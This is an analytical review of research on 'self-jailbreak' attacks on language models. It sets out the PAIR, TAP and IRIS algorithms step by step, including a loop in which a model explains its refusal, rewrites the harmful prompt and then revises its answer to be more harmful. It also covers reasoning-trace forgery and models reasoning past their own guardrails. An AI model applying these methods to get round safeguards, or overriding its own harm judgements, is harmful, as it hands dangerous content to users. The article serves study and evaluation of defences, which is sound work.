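# Self-explanation and self-jailbreak attacks on language models

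## Jailbreaks, refusals and the three things called self-jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or a convincing phishing email. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces jailbreaks to the same tendencies that make models useful, which are following instructions and continuing text along patterns from their training data. In a self-jailbreak, the model writes, or appears to have written, some of the text that undoes the refusal. Researchers have used this name, or similar ones, for three different events, one of which involves no attacker.

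### How a model learns to refuse

A pretrained language model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights until it gives those refusals a high probability. They usually mix these pairs with many more ordinary questions and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusal pairs making up about 5% of the fine-tuning data were often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

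Many developers also train models on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model earns reward for the kind they prefer. Related methods fit the model to the comparisons directly, or take the comparisons from another AI. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes the result of such training as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies harmful requests and declines them.

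In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models pick up on linguistic cues in the training requests, including harmless ones, and so refuse innocent questions too. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal* by Kim and Kim (2026), a model may refuse a question about where to shoot a good photo as if it were about how to shoot a person. Kim and Kim split the refusals in training data into a stock statement of refusal and a rationale for it. The stock statement pushed models towards superficial cues. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level, so models can learn the reason for a refusal at least partly separately from the refusal itself.

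The training method also changes a model's internal workings. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on three models of eight or nine billion parameters: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and preference optimisation. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, can still be adjusted by small corrections, and works without reducing general ability, but no method achieved all three.

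OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT models traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which the user could want for a public holiday or for a bomb. The newer training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity, so a model can give a partial answer. Most experiments on self-jailbreaking still classify each outcome as either compliance or refusal.

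### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate speakers, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that this sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, its own reasoning and any web pages it has fetched. Special markers divide the sequence into roles with different degrees of authority. The model is meant to treat user text as external and possibly hostile, use tool output without ever obeying it, and trust and continue its own earlier answers and reasoning. Developers rely on these boundaries to keep text from gaining authority it lacks, but Ye and colleagues find that models often go by how a passage sounds instead of how it is marked.

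The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set this out formally. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a response of $L$ tokens, the probability of the response is

$$q(x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+L}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} q(x_{n+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n+i-1}).$$

Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. The formula does not distinguish the user's words from the model's. If the model has written "this looks like a school project", that sentence becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow.

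Reasoning models have far more of their own text to condition on because their developers train them to write out extended reasoning before they answer. This training uses supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning or both. The resulting text is called the reasoning trace, and a product may show, summarise or hide it. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) notes in a review of the evidence that a trace can improve safety by giving the model room to assess the intent behind a request and correct itself, but that it also gives attackers a new target.

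### Attacks that learn from a refusal

An attacker with black-box access can send text to a model and read its replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. In a survey of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this as access in which the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, gradients, internal activations or the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. White-box access includes these internals, which anyone can inspect if the model's weights are public.

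The early automated attacks on chat models included white-box ones that searched for strings of tokens to append to a request. The strings often made no sense to a human reader, and the search was expensive, at around 256,000 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' comparison. Their own method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), needs only black-box access and writes ordinary prose. It works in a loop:

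1. An attacker model receives an objective and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
3. A judge decides whether the answer amounts to a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes another candidate.

The attacker model receives the whole history, while the target receives each candidate prompt without any earlier context. PAIR runs thirty of these loops in parallel, each for at most three rounds, so it uses at most ninety queries per request. On a set of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 88% against Vicuna, an open model, and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

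Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop into a tree. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several variants at each step. An evaluator model removes off-topic variants before they are sent to the target, and after the target replies, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. PAIR corresponds roughly to a single branch of this tree. Branching contributed most to the success rate. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP reached 84%, compared with 48% for a version that wrote one variant per step. Pruning mainly saved queries. Without it, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

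PAIR and TAP both date from 2023, as do most of the models they beat. Mia and colleagues report that newer models refuse plainly harmful requests more reliably, but find that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. The idea that has lasted is that the attacker model can use a refusal as some feedback on what to change. In PAIR and TAP, though, a second model makes the changes. In Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments, that model was Vicuna-13B, which is smaller than the commercial models it attacked.

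### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ and a target $f$, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the $N$ prompts that the attack produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's answer cut off at $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula looks innocent, but $T$ and $c$ can both move the result a long way. With the crude judges of earlier papers, changing the length of the answers alone shifted the rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that comparisons across papers had been close to meaningless.

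The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. Chao and colleagues tested six automated judges on 100 pairs of prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time. It mislabelled 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, raised fewer false alarms (7%) but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. The team chose it because it was cautious about labelling answers as jailbreaks. That choice should lower PAIR's published success rates, though each of an attack's ninety tries is another chance for the judge to count a harmless answer as a jailbreak.

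A GPT-4 judge counted TAP's attacks on GPT-4 as successful for 45 of 50 requests (90%). When Mehrotra and colleagues read the same answers themselves, they counted 37 (74%). A poor judge can also make the attack itself less effective, since the search stops when the judge reports a success. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because the weaker judge kept reporting success too early.

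There is also the matter of what a success is worth. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published rate of 43% for an attack that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many earlier judges had counted any answer without an explicit refusal. The StrongREJECT judge scores usefulness instead:

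$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

The StrongREJECT rubric gives a refusal zero, regardless of what else the response contains. It scores other answers by averaging their ratings for being specific and convincing, so a vague but compliant answer rated 0.25 and 0.5 scores 0.375. Compared with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that rewording a prompt to get past a refusal tends to make the model worse at the task.

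Four collections of requests recur in the experiments on self-jailbreaking:

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), holds about 500 harmful instructions. It is repetitive: Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 prompts ask how to make a bomb. PAIR's designers drew a subset of 50 from it, which later work reuses.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images.
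- StrongREJECT has 313 questions in six categories, with answers that a grader can check.
- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, both direct requests and disguised ones, along with harmless look-alikes. Its makers took the disguises from logs of real chatbot users and intended the set for safety training as well as for study.

### Three events, one name

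Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant whose developers trained it never to reveal how a detective novel ends.

A customer asks for the novel's ending and the assistant refuses. The customer asks it to explain the refusal and then to reword the question. It produces a question about how the novel resolves its themes, the customer submits that, and the assistant names the murderer. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) uses "self-jailbreak" in this sense, where a model rewrites a prompt to get past its own refusal. The paper's method, IRIS (Iterative Refinement Induced Self-Jailbreak), has the target model refine the prompts, a job that PAIR and TAP give to a separate attacker model. (An unrelated white-box attack from 2025, which Peng and colleagues list, is also called IRIS.) *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1,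 an open-weight reasoning model, also acted as both attacker and target, writing jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

Suppose the assistant is now a reasoning model that displays its trace. The customer notices that it tends to reason about whether a reader has already finished the book, so the customer's next message includes a passage in that style, which concludes that this reader has finished and that the ending is no spoiler. The assistant continues as if it had reached that conclusion itself. Papers tend to describe such attacks as hijacking or forgery. *Asynchronous Reasoning* mentions H-CoT, which hijacks the reasoning process to get around refusal, and Ye and colleagues call their attack CoT (chain of thought) Forgery. In a forgery, an auxiliary model writes text that resembles the target's reasoning, and the attack depends on the target treating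 that text as its own.

In the last case the customer simply asks for the ending. The assistant notes in its reasoning that endings are off limits, then supposes that the customer has probably read the book, and gives the ending away. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reserves the term "self-jailbreak" for cases like this, in which a model reasons its way past its guardrails without the user trying to jailbreak or deceive it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for cases in which the model first recognises that a request is harmful and then overrides that judgement later in its reasoning.

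The two definitions only partly overlap. If a model assumes the user is benign and never recognizes the harm, Yong and Bach can count the case as self-jailbreak, but Mao and colleagues classify it as a failure to identify harm. Mao and colleagues do count cases where the model recognizes a disguised WildJailbreak request as harmful and answers anyway. Such cases are not spontaneous in the stricter sense, because the user disguised the request.

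All three events rely on the dependence in the formula for text generation, where words that the model wrote, or seems to have written, become part of the input and change what it does next. For reasoning models, *First Token Matters* (2026) describes attacks on the reasoning as a way to weaponise the mechanism behind spontaneous self-jailbreaking. The cases differ in who supplies the words. In IRIS, the model writes them because an attacker asks it to. In a hijacking or a forgery, the attacker supplies them, either copied or faked. In the spontaneous case, the model writes them without being asked.

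This also affects what a success rate means. Yong and Bach report one for models under no attack. They enter the StrongREJECT questions unchanged, and the judge rates only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A high rate there means that asking once is often enough. Ramesh and colleagues use the same term for requests that got through after up to four rounds of rewriting, so a high rate in their work means that a persistent user can get past the refusal.

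## How IRIS turns a model's explanation of its refusal into a new prompt

IRIS rewrites requests in rounds, following a short algorithm that Ramesh and colleagues first posted in May 2024. They wanted to know whether models like GPT-4, as they become more capable, also become better at helping someone bypass their own safeguards. In IRIS's first stage, the target model explains its refusal and rewrites the request until it gives an answer. In the second, it rates the answer for harmfulness and writes a more harmful one. PAIR and TAP had revised only prompts, so revising the output was also new.

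### Self-refinement before IRIS

Both stages resemble a technique that researchers had developed for ordinary writing and programming. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write a draft, criticise it and then revise it, with no extra training. Ramesh and colleagues do not cite this work, but the loop is nearly the same. For a task $x$ and a draft $y_t$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ first writes feedback and then a new draft:

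$$fb_t=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=\mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}}\,\|\,x\,\|\,y_0\,\|\,fb_0\,\|\dots\|\,y_t\,\|\,fb_t).$$

The symbol $\|$ means that pieces of text are joined, and the two $p$ terms are instructions with worked examples. The second formula includes every earlier draft and comment so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop runs until the draft meets a stopping condition, for at most four rounds.

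The gains varied widely by task. When people or a GPT-4 judge compared GPT-4's replies in a dialogue, they preferred the refined version to the first draft 74.6% of the time. In a task where the model had to fit 20 to 30 given concepts into a sentence, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, its score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to models failing to notice their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. The gain grew to 5% or more when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong.

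The content of the feedback also mattered, but more for some tasks than others. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it rewrote code to run faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions.

Jailbreaking looks like a good fit for this kind of loop because a refusal is easier to spot than a wrong step in a proof. A few lines of code can detect a refusal without the model's help. The model's explanation of its refusal can then serve as the feedback.

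### The algorithm

An attacker writes a small program that exchanges messages with the model. After the attacker supplies a request, the program does the rest:

1. It sends the current prompt to the target. In the first round this is the plain harmful request.
2. It counts the words in the reply. If there are fewer than 20, it treats the reply as a refusal. Otherwise it treats the reply as an answer and goes to step 5.
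3. After a refusal, it asks the model to explain why the attempt failed.
4. It asks the model for a modified version of the prompt and returns to step 1 with that version. It gives up after four rounds.
5. Once it has an answer, it asks the model to rate the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and to revise it towards the top of the scale.

In the published pseudocode, the program never stores the model's explanation, and the request for a rewrite takes only the current prompt as its input. The explanation can therefore affect the rewrite only by being in the conversation when the model writes the new prompt. Ramesh and colleagues included the explanation step because models such as GPT-4 tended to refuse immediately when asked outright to improve a failed harmful prompt.

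The 20-word test is crude, but it suited the models of the time, which often refused in one short sentence. It also needs no judge model, whereas PAIR and TAP call one after every attempt. But it measures only length, so a refusal with a long explanation passes as an answer, and so does a long, harmless essay on the general subject. Ramesh and colleagues explain that the final step asks for something worse because a long reply might contain only safe educational material.

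Stopping too early does less damage in IRIS than it did in TAP with a weak judge, because a false alarm still leads to the final step, which is another chance to get harmful text. The word count also isn't used to calculate the published success rates, since a person read the final outputs.

Unlike TAP, IRIS does not check whether the rewritten prompts stay on topic. The model could in principle rewrite a harmful request as a harmless one and answer that instead, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the rewritten prompts always asked for the same harmful behaviour as the originals. They ran the rewriting stage at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, so two runs on the same request can produce different prompts. For the final step, they had the model always choose the most likely token. They used no system prompt, the instructions that a developer normally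 places before a conversation.

### Counting the queries

In the bookshop example, the program uses five queries. The first asks for the novel's ending, and the assistant refuses. The second gets the explanation and the third gets the rewrite. In the second round, the fourth query asks the rewritten question, which the assistant answers, and the fifth covers the rating and revision.

Each failed round costs three queries, while a successful one costs a single query plus the final step. Success in round $k$ therefore costs $3(k-1)+2=3k-1$ queries:

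| Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|
| The model answers the original request | 2 |
| One refusal, then an answer | 5 |
| Two refusals, then an answer | 8 |
| Three refusals, then an answer | 11 |
| Four refusals, and the program gives up | 12 |

Ramesh and colleagues give a maximum of $3N+1$ queries, which is 13 for $N=4$ rounds. The algorithm as printed can't reach this maximum, because a run that fails in all four rounds stops before sending its last rewrite and never gets to the final step.

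The paper reports averages of 5.3 queries for GPT-4 Turbo and 6.7 for GPT-4. Going by the table, a typical request to GPT-4 Turbo probably needed one rewrite, while the GPT-4 average falls between one rewrite and two. The GPT-4 average is slightly puzzling because the paper also reports that more than 80% of runs used only one or two iterations. If that held for GPT-4 alone, the average would be below $0.8\times5+0.2\times12=6.4$, even if every other run used the full 12 queries.

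The 80% may pool several models. The team may instead have left out the opening request, which they assumed would be refused, and counted an explanation, a rewrite and a fresh attempt as one round. Success would then take 4, 7, 10 or 13 queries, which matches the stated maximum and is consistent with an average of 6.7. This is a guess about how the queries were counted, and it changes the count for a given run by only one. TAP needed more than 20 queries on the same set of requests.

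### The experiment of April 2024

Ramesh and colleagues ran their main experiment on 14 April 2024 with the then-latest versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from June 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, released five days before the experiment. They used the 50 AdvBench requests that PAIR's designers had selected, on subjects including explosives, hacking, identity theft, stalking and financial crime.

One in-house annotator judged which attacks had worked, counting an attack as successful if the final output responded to the original request and contained relevant harmful content. The team chose a person over GPT-4 because GPT-4 produces false positives as a judge. Before starting, the annotator labelled 30 training examples and agreed with the researchers on all of them. This shows that the annotator had learned the researchers' standard, but not whether other people would judge the attacks the same way. Nobody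 else labelled the full set as a check.

The published comparison looks like this, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 98% (6.7) | 92% (5.3) |
| IRIS, two independent trials | 100% (12.9) | 98% (10.3) |
| TAP | 74% (28.8) | 76% (22.5) |
| PAIR | 60% (39.6) | 44% (47.1) |

In the second row, a request counts as a success if either of two separate runs succeeded. A single run succeeded on 49 of the 50 requests against GPT-4 and 46 against GPT-4 Turbo. With two runs, the counts were 50 and 49.

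The team also tested IRIS on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, 55% of them newly written and the rest taken from earlier collections. IRIS succeeded on 96% of them against GPT-4 Turbo and 95% against GPT-4o, with an average of fewer than five queries for each model. This is useful support for the main result because the AdvBench requests were already old and well known, but it is only partly independent, since 18% of the JailbreakBench behaviours came from AdvBench.

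Results on Meta's open Llama models were much more mixed. The table gives the success rate for each generation and size, again with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Generation | 8B (8 billion parameters) | 70B (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18% (4.3) | 44% (5.6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% (4.6) | 94% (4.4) |

The success rate rises with model size within each generation, and from one generation to the next at the same size. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to stronger models being better at following the algorithm's instructions, and a model that can't rewrite a prompt well is poor at jailbreaking even itself.

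Part of Llama 3 8B's apparent robustness may also have come from the program's length test, which treats any reply of at least 20 words as an answer and ends the rewriting. The model withstood the attack on 41 of 50 requests, yet the average run took only 4.3 queries. If that average includes the failures, at most 11 of them can have gone through all four rounds, which take 12 queries in total. In the other 30 or more, a reply must have passed the length test and the program must have moved on to the final step, where it still got nothing harmful. Some of those replies may have been long refusals.

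### How much fifty requests can show

A 98% success rate on 50 requests means one failure. With so few requests, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval fails. The formula is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of requests. For 49 successes out of 50, it gives a range from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible success rates above 100%.

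*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines this problem for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred items. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the result that justifies the familiar formula for large samples. In simulations with small samples, intervals based on it contained the true value less often than they should have. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson score interval, which is

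$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

IRIS succeeded against GPT-4 on 98% of 50 requests, which gives a Wilson interval of 89.5% to 99.6%. The data therefore fit an attack that fails on one request in ten about as well as one that almost never fails. The phrase "near-perfect" in the paper's title describes the result in this sample better than the attack's underlying success rate.

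By the same formula, TAP's 74% against GPT-4 has an interval of about 60% to 84%. This is well below the interval for IRIS, so chance in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the gap. The evidence for a gap is weaker against GPT-4 Turbo, where the interval for IRIS (81% to 97%) slightly overlaps the one for TAP (63% to 86%). On JailbreakBench, with 100 requests, the 96% for GPT-4 Turbo has an interval of 90% to 98%.

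These ranges reflect only chance variation in which requests ended up in the set, and are calculated as if the requests were independent. They don't include errors by the annotator or differences in how two teams ran their experiments.

### Was it a fair race?

Ramesh and colleagues took their figures for PAIR and TAP from Mehrotra and colleagues, whose experiments differed from theirs in several ways.

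The 44% figure for PAIR against GPT-4 Turbo seems to come from the wrong table. The comparison is meant to use human judgements, and the other three figures for the older methods match Mehrotra and colleagues' human ratings, but this one matches their GPT-4 judge's ratings. Using their human raters' figure of 58% cuts the lead of IRIS over PAIR on that model from 48 points to 34.

Mehrotra and colleagues also attacked a different version of GPT-4 Turbo, a preview from November 2023, while the IRIS team used the April 2024 release. Versions of a model can differ in how well they resist attacks. IRIS succeeded on 86% of requests with a January 2024 version and 92% with the April one, although that is a difference of only three requests.

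The table undercounts the model calls that TAP and PAIR make, because Mehrotra and colleagues counted only messages to the target and left out calls to the attacker model and the judge. IRIS calls no other model, and its total includes the explanations and rewrites. Its advantage in total model calls is probably larger than the table suggests.

Answer length biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Mehrotra and colleagues cut the target's replies off at 150 tokens, about a paragraph, while Ramesh and colleagues set no such limit. A longer answer has more room for harmful detail, and Mazeika and colleagues had already found that length alone can shift success rates substantially. Mehrotra and colleagues also mixed the outputs of different methods and hid from raters which method had produced each one, while the IRIS annotator read only IRIS outputs.

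A larger difficulty is that IRIS changes several things at once. It adds the explanation and the final revision, and it uses GPT-4 to write the prompts, where PAIR and TAP used Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 might have outperformed Vicuna-13B even without the explanation. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) gives good reason to think so. It covers more than 600 attacker-target pairings, with 22 models that the researchers had "unlocked" to carry out attacks. Against a fixed set of targets, an attacker's average success rate rose linearly with its score on a test of general ability. Attacks worked well only when the attacker was at least as capable as the target.

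By that measure, Vicuna-13B was far weaker than GPT-4. IRIS uses the same model as attacker and target, so the two are equally capable and stay that way as models improve. This may be the design's most important property, because an attacker who relies on a fixed helper model falls behind with each new release. Equal ability is not enough, however. The models in the 2025 experiments had been unlocked first, and an ordinary commercial model may decline to help. When Ramesh and colleagues tried IRIS on Anthropic's Claude 3 models, those models resisted the rewriting stage, and the team had to use prompts that GPT-4 models had written.

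Running TAP with GPT-4 as the attacker, on the same model versions and with the same annotator, would have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the model writing the prompts. Without that test, the figures support the claim that IRIS as a whole beat the published versions of TAP and PAIR in 2024, but they don't show how much of its advantage came from self-explanation.

### Disclosure and later models

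Before publishing, Ramesh and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI and Anthropic so that the companies could prepare defences. They warned that the prompts in the paper might therefore no longer work. They judged the risk of publication to be fairly low because manual jailbreaks with similar effects were already public. They also noted that the program's messages to the model follow a single fixed format, which may be easy for a defender to detect, but they tested no defences.

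The scores of 98% and 92% are therefore for two models from 2023 and early 2024, tested before any such fixes. The version of the paper that Ramesh and colleagues published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, also includes results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Those are the newest models in the paper, and several generations have been released since.

Two attacks share the name IRIS, so results on newer systems can be misleading. Huang (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports IRIS success rates of 48% on OpenAI's o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini, both reasoning models. Those results are for the unrelated white-box method, in which the target model doesn't explain or rewrite anything.

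Results for related attacks give some idea of how such scores change over time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks under common rules, with a fixed number of queries for each type of attack. They did not include IRIS, but they did include TAP, which succeeded on 36% of requests against GPT-4o and 17% against Claude Sonnet 4 with 80 queries per request. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 88% for TAP against GPT-4o, as judged by humans. The requests, judge and query limits all differed, so the drop can't be attributed to improvements in the model alone.

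Luo and Han also included a baseline that bears directly on IRIS. Any attack with several tries has an advantage over a single request, because models answer with some randomness and one success is enough. In their notation, the success rate over $N$ attempts on each request $d$ in a set $D$ is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{@N}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n\le N} I(Q_{d,n}),$$

where $I$ is 1 if attempt $Q_{d,n}$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The maximum means that a request with one success and nine failures counts the same as one with ten successes. To measure how much this contributes, they sent the plain harmful requests over and over, with no disguise. On Vicuna, five attempts broke through on 58% of requests and 80 attempts on 98%. On GPT-4o the same increase took the rate only from 7% to 11%.

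These were the same 100 JailbreakBench requests on which IRIS had scored 95% against GPT-4o, with fewer than five queries on average. The judges differed, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests, but the gap is too wide for repetition alone to explain the IRIS result.

Luo and Han also found that well-known fixed scripts telling a model to play an unrestricted character had stopped working on stronger models. Three such scripts scored between 0% and 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, below the plain requests, probably because developers had trained against them. IRIS is harder to train against in one respect, because the model writes a new prompt for each request, but the fixed messages used to request the explanation and the rewrite are as easy to train against as any other script.

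More recent models resist automated attacks far better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares four families of attack on three Anthropic models. Tree search, the family that includes TAP, was the strongest against all three, succeeding in 5% to 9% of attempts. Iterative refinement, the approach closest to IRIS, came second. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges ruled the output harmful, a stricter standard than one annotator's decision.

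Those percentages are shares of individual attempts, while the IRIS figures are shares of requests that the model complied with at any point in a run, so the fall from 98% is smaller than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts at the same request would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others, so the true figure for a persistent attacker could be well below 64%.

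## What the explanation step contributes to the attack

Ramesh and colleagues put self-explanation in their paper's title and call it crucial for getting well-aligned models to obey. However, neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run that skips the explanation and goes straight from the refusal to the rewrite. The team did remove or replace other parts of IRIS, and the results suggest that on at least one model the explanation contributed much less to the attack's success than the title implies.

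### Two ways an explanation could help

The explanation might help by identifying what caused the refusal. In the bookshop example, the assistant might explain that it refused because the customer had asked outright who the murderer was, and the new question could then be less direct. If so, the content of the explanation matters, and a vague one would be useless.

Alternatively, the explanation might work by getting the model to cooperate, in which case almost any explanation would do. Suppose the assistant says only that shop policy forbids spoilers, which the customer already knew. Explaining a refusal is still a harmless task, and once the assistant has begun to discuss why the question failed, a request to reword it looks like a continuation of the discussion.

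Ramesh and colleagues give the second account, that the explanation keeps the model from rejecting the request for a rewrite. The sample conversations in their appendix fit this. The explanations are only excerpts, but they mention guidelines and user safety in terms that could apply to nearly any refusal. The program attributes the refusal to an unnamed AI bot, so nothing in the question indicates that the model is explaining its own behaviour. The request for a rewrite also comes with a protective-sounding purpose, which might secure the model's help even without a prior explanation.

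The diagnostic account depends on how well a model can identify its own limits. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) describes an earlier attack in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote prompts against itself. The attack assumes that a model understands its own safety alignment better than that of other models. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested a related ability by having four models predict whether they would refuse 300 requests, each in three wordings. The models then received the same requests in a fresh conversation that did not include their predictions. Prediction accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

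Accuracy can look good simply because most requests are easy to call, so Gondil also computed a measure of sensitivity:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0, and one with 95% hits and 5% false alarms scores 3.29. Overall, the four models scored between 2.40 and 3.51. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 on requests that it usually answered and sometimes refused, which is about the score for 60% hits and 40% false alarms.

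IRIS has to work near the boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers, because a rewrite succeeds by moving a request across it. Predicting a refusal is also easier than knowing which part of the wording caused it. Gondil did not have the models predict each other's refusals. High accuracy on clear cases doesn't establish that a model has special insight into itself, because most people could guess that a chatbot will refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

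Three more versions of IRIS would distinguish the cooperation account from the diagnosis account: one with no explanation, one in which the model first explains something unrelated, and one in which the program inserts an explanation that another model wrote. If the unrelated explanation worked as well as an explanation of the refusal, cooperation would be the better account. If only explanations of the refusal worked, regardless of which model wrote them, diagnosis would be the better account.

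### What the ablations measured

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. In their first ablation, Ramesh and colleagues left out the attack's final step of rating and revising the target's answer. With two trials per request, the shortened attack succeeded on 68% of requests against GPT-4 and 54% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 100% and 98% for the full attack. The final step therefore added 16 of the 50 successes against GPT-4 and 22 of the 49 against GPT-4 Turbo.

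A single trial of the shortened attack would do worse. If every trial had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the GPT-4 result would give

$$1-(1-p)^2=0.68,\qquad p\approx 0.43,$$

and the same sum for GPT-4 Turbo gives about 0.32. Some requests are harder than others, so the true single-trial rates were probably somewhat higher than this, though no higher than 68% and 54%.

The second ablation kept the final step but changed the text that the target model had to rate. Instead of the answer from IRIS, the model received a harmless answer to the original request, irrelevant text or a stock one-sentence refusal. These versions involved no explanation or rewriting.

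| Target | Answer from IRIS | Harmless answer | Irrelevant text | Stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 92% | 80% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 86% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the two Claude models, the first column starts from prompts that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten.

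Irrelevant text can work because the final message also repeats the original request. This gives the model enough information to write a harmful answer from scratch, so the text it is supposed to rate may be mostly a pretext. On the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, one such message succeeded about as often as TAP did using more than 20 queries on an earlier version.

For that model, the explanation can't have contributed much. The full attack succeeded on 46 requests, and the final step alone, with a harmless answer, succeeded on 40. Even that gap is uncertain, because the Wilson intervals for the two rates (81% to 97% and 67% to 89%) overlap. Explaining and rewriting without the final step reached only 54% with two trials.

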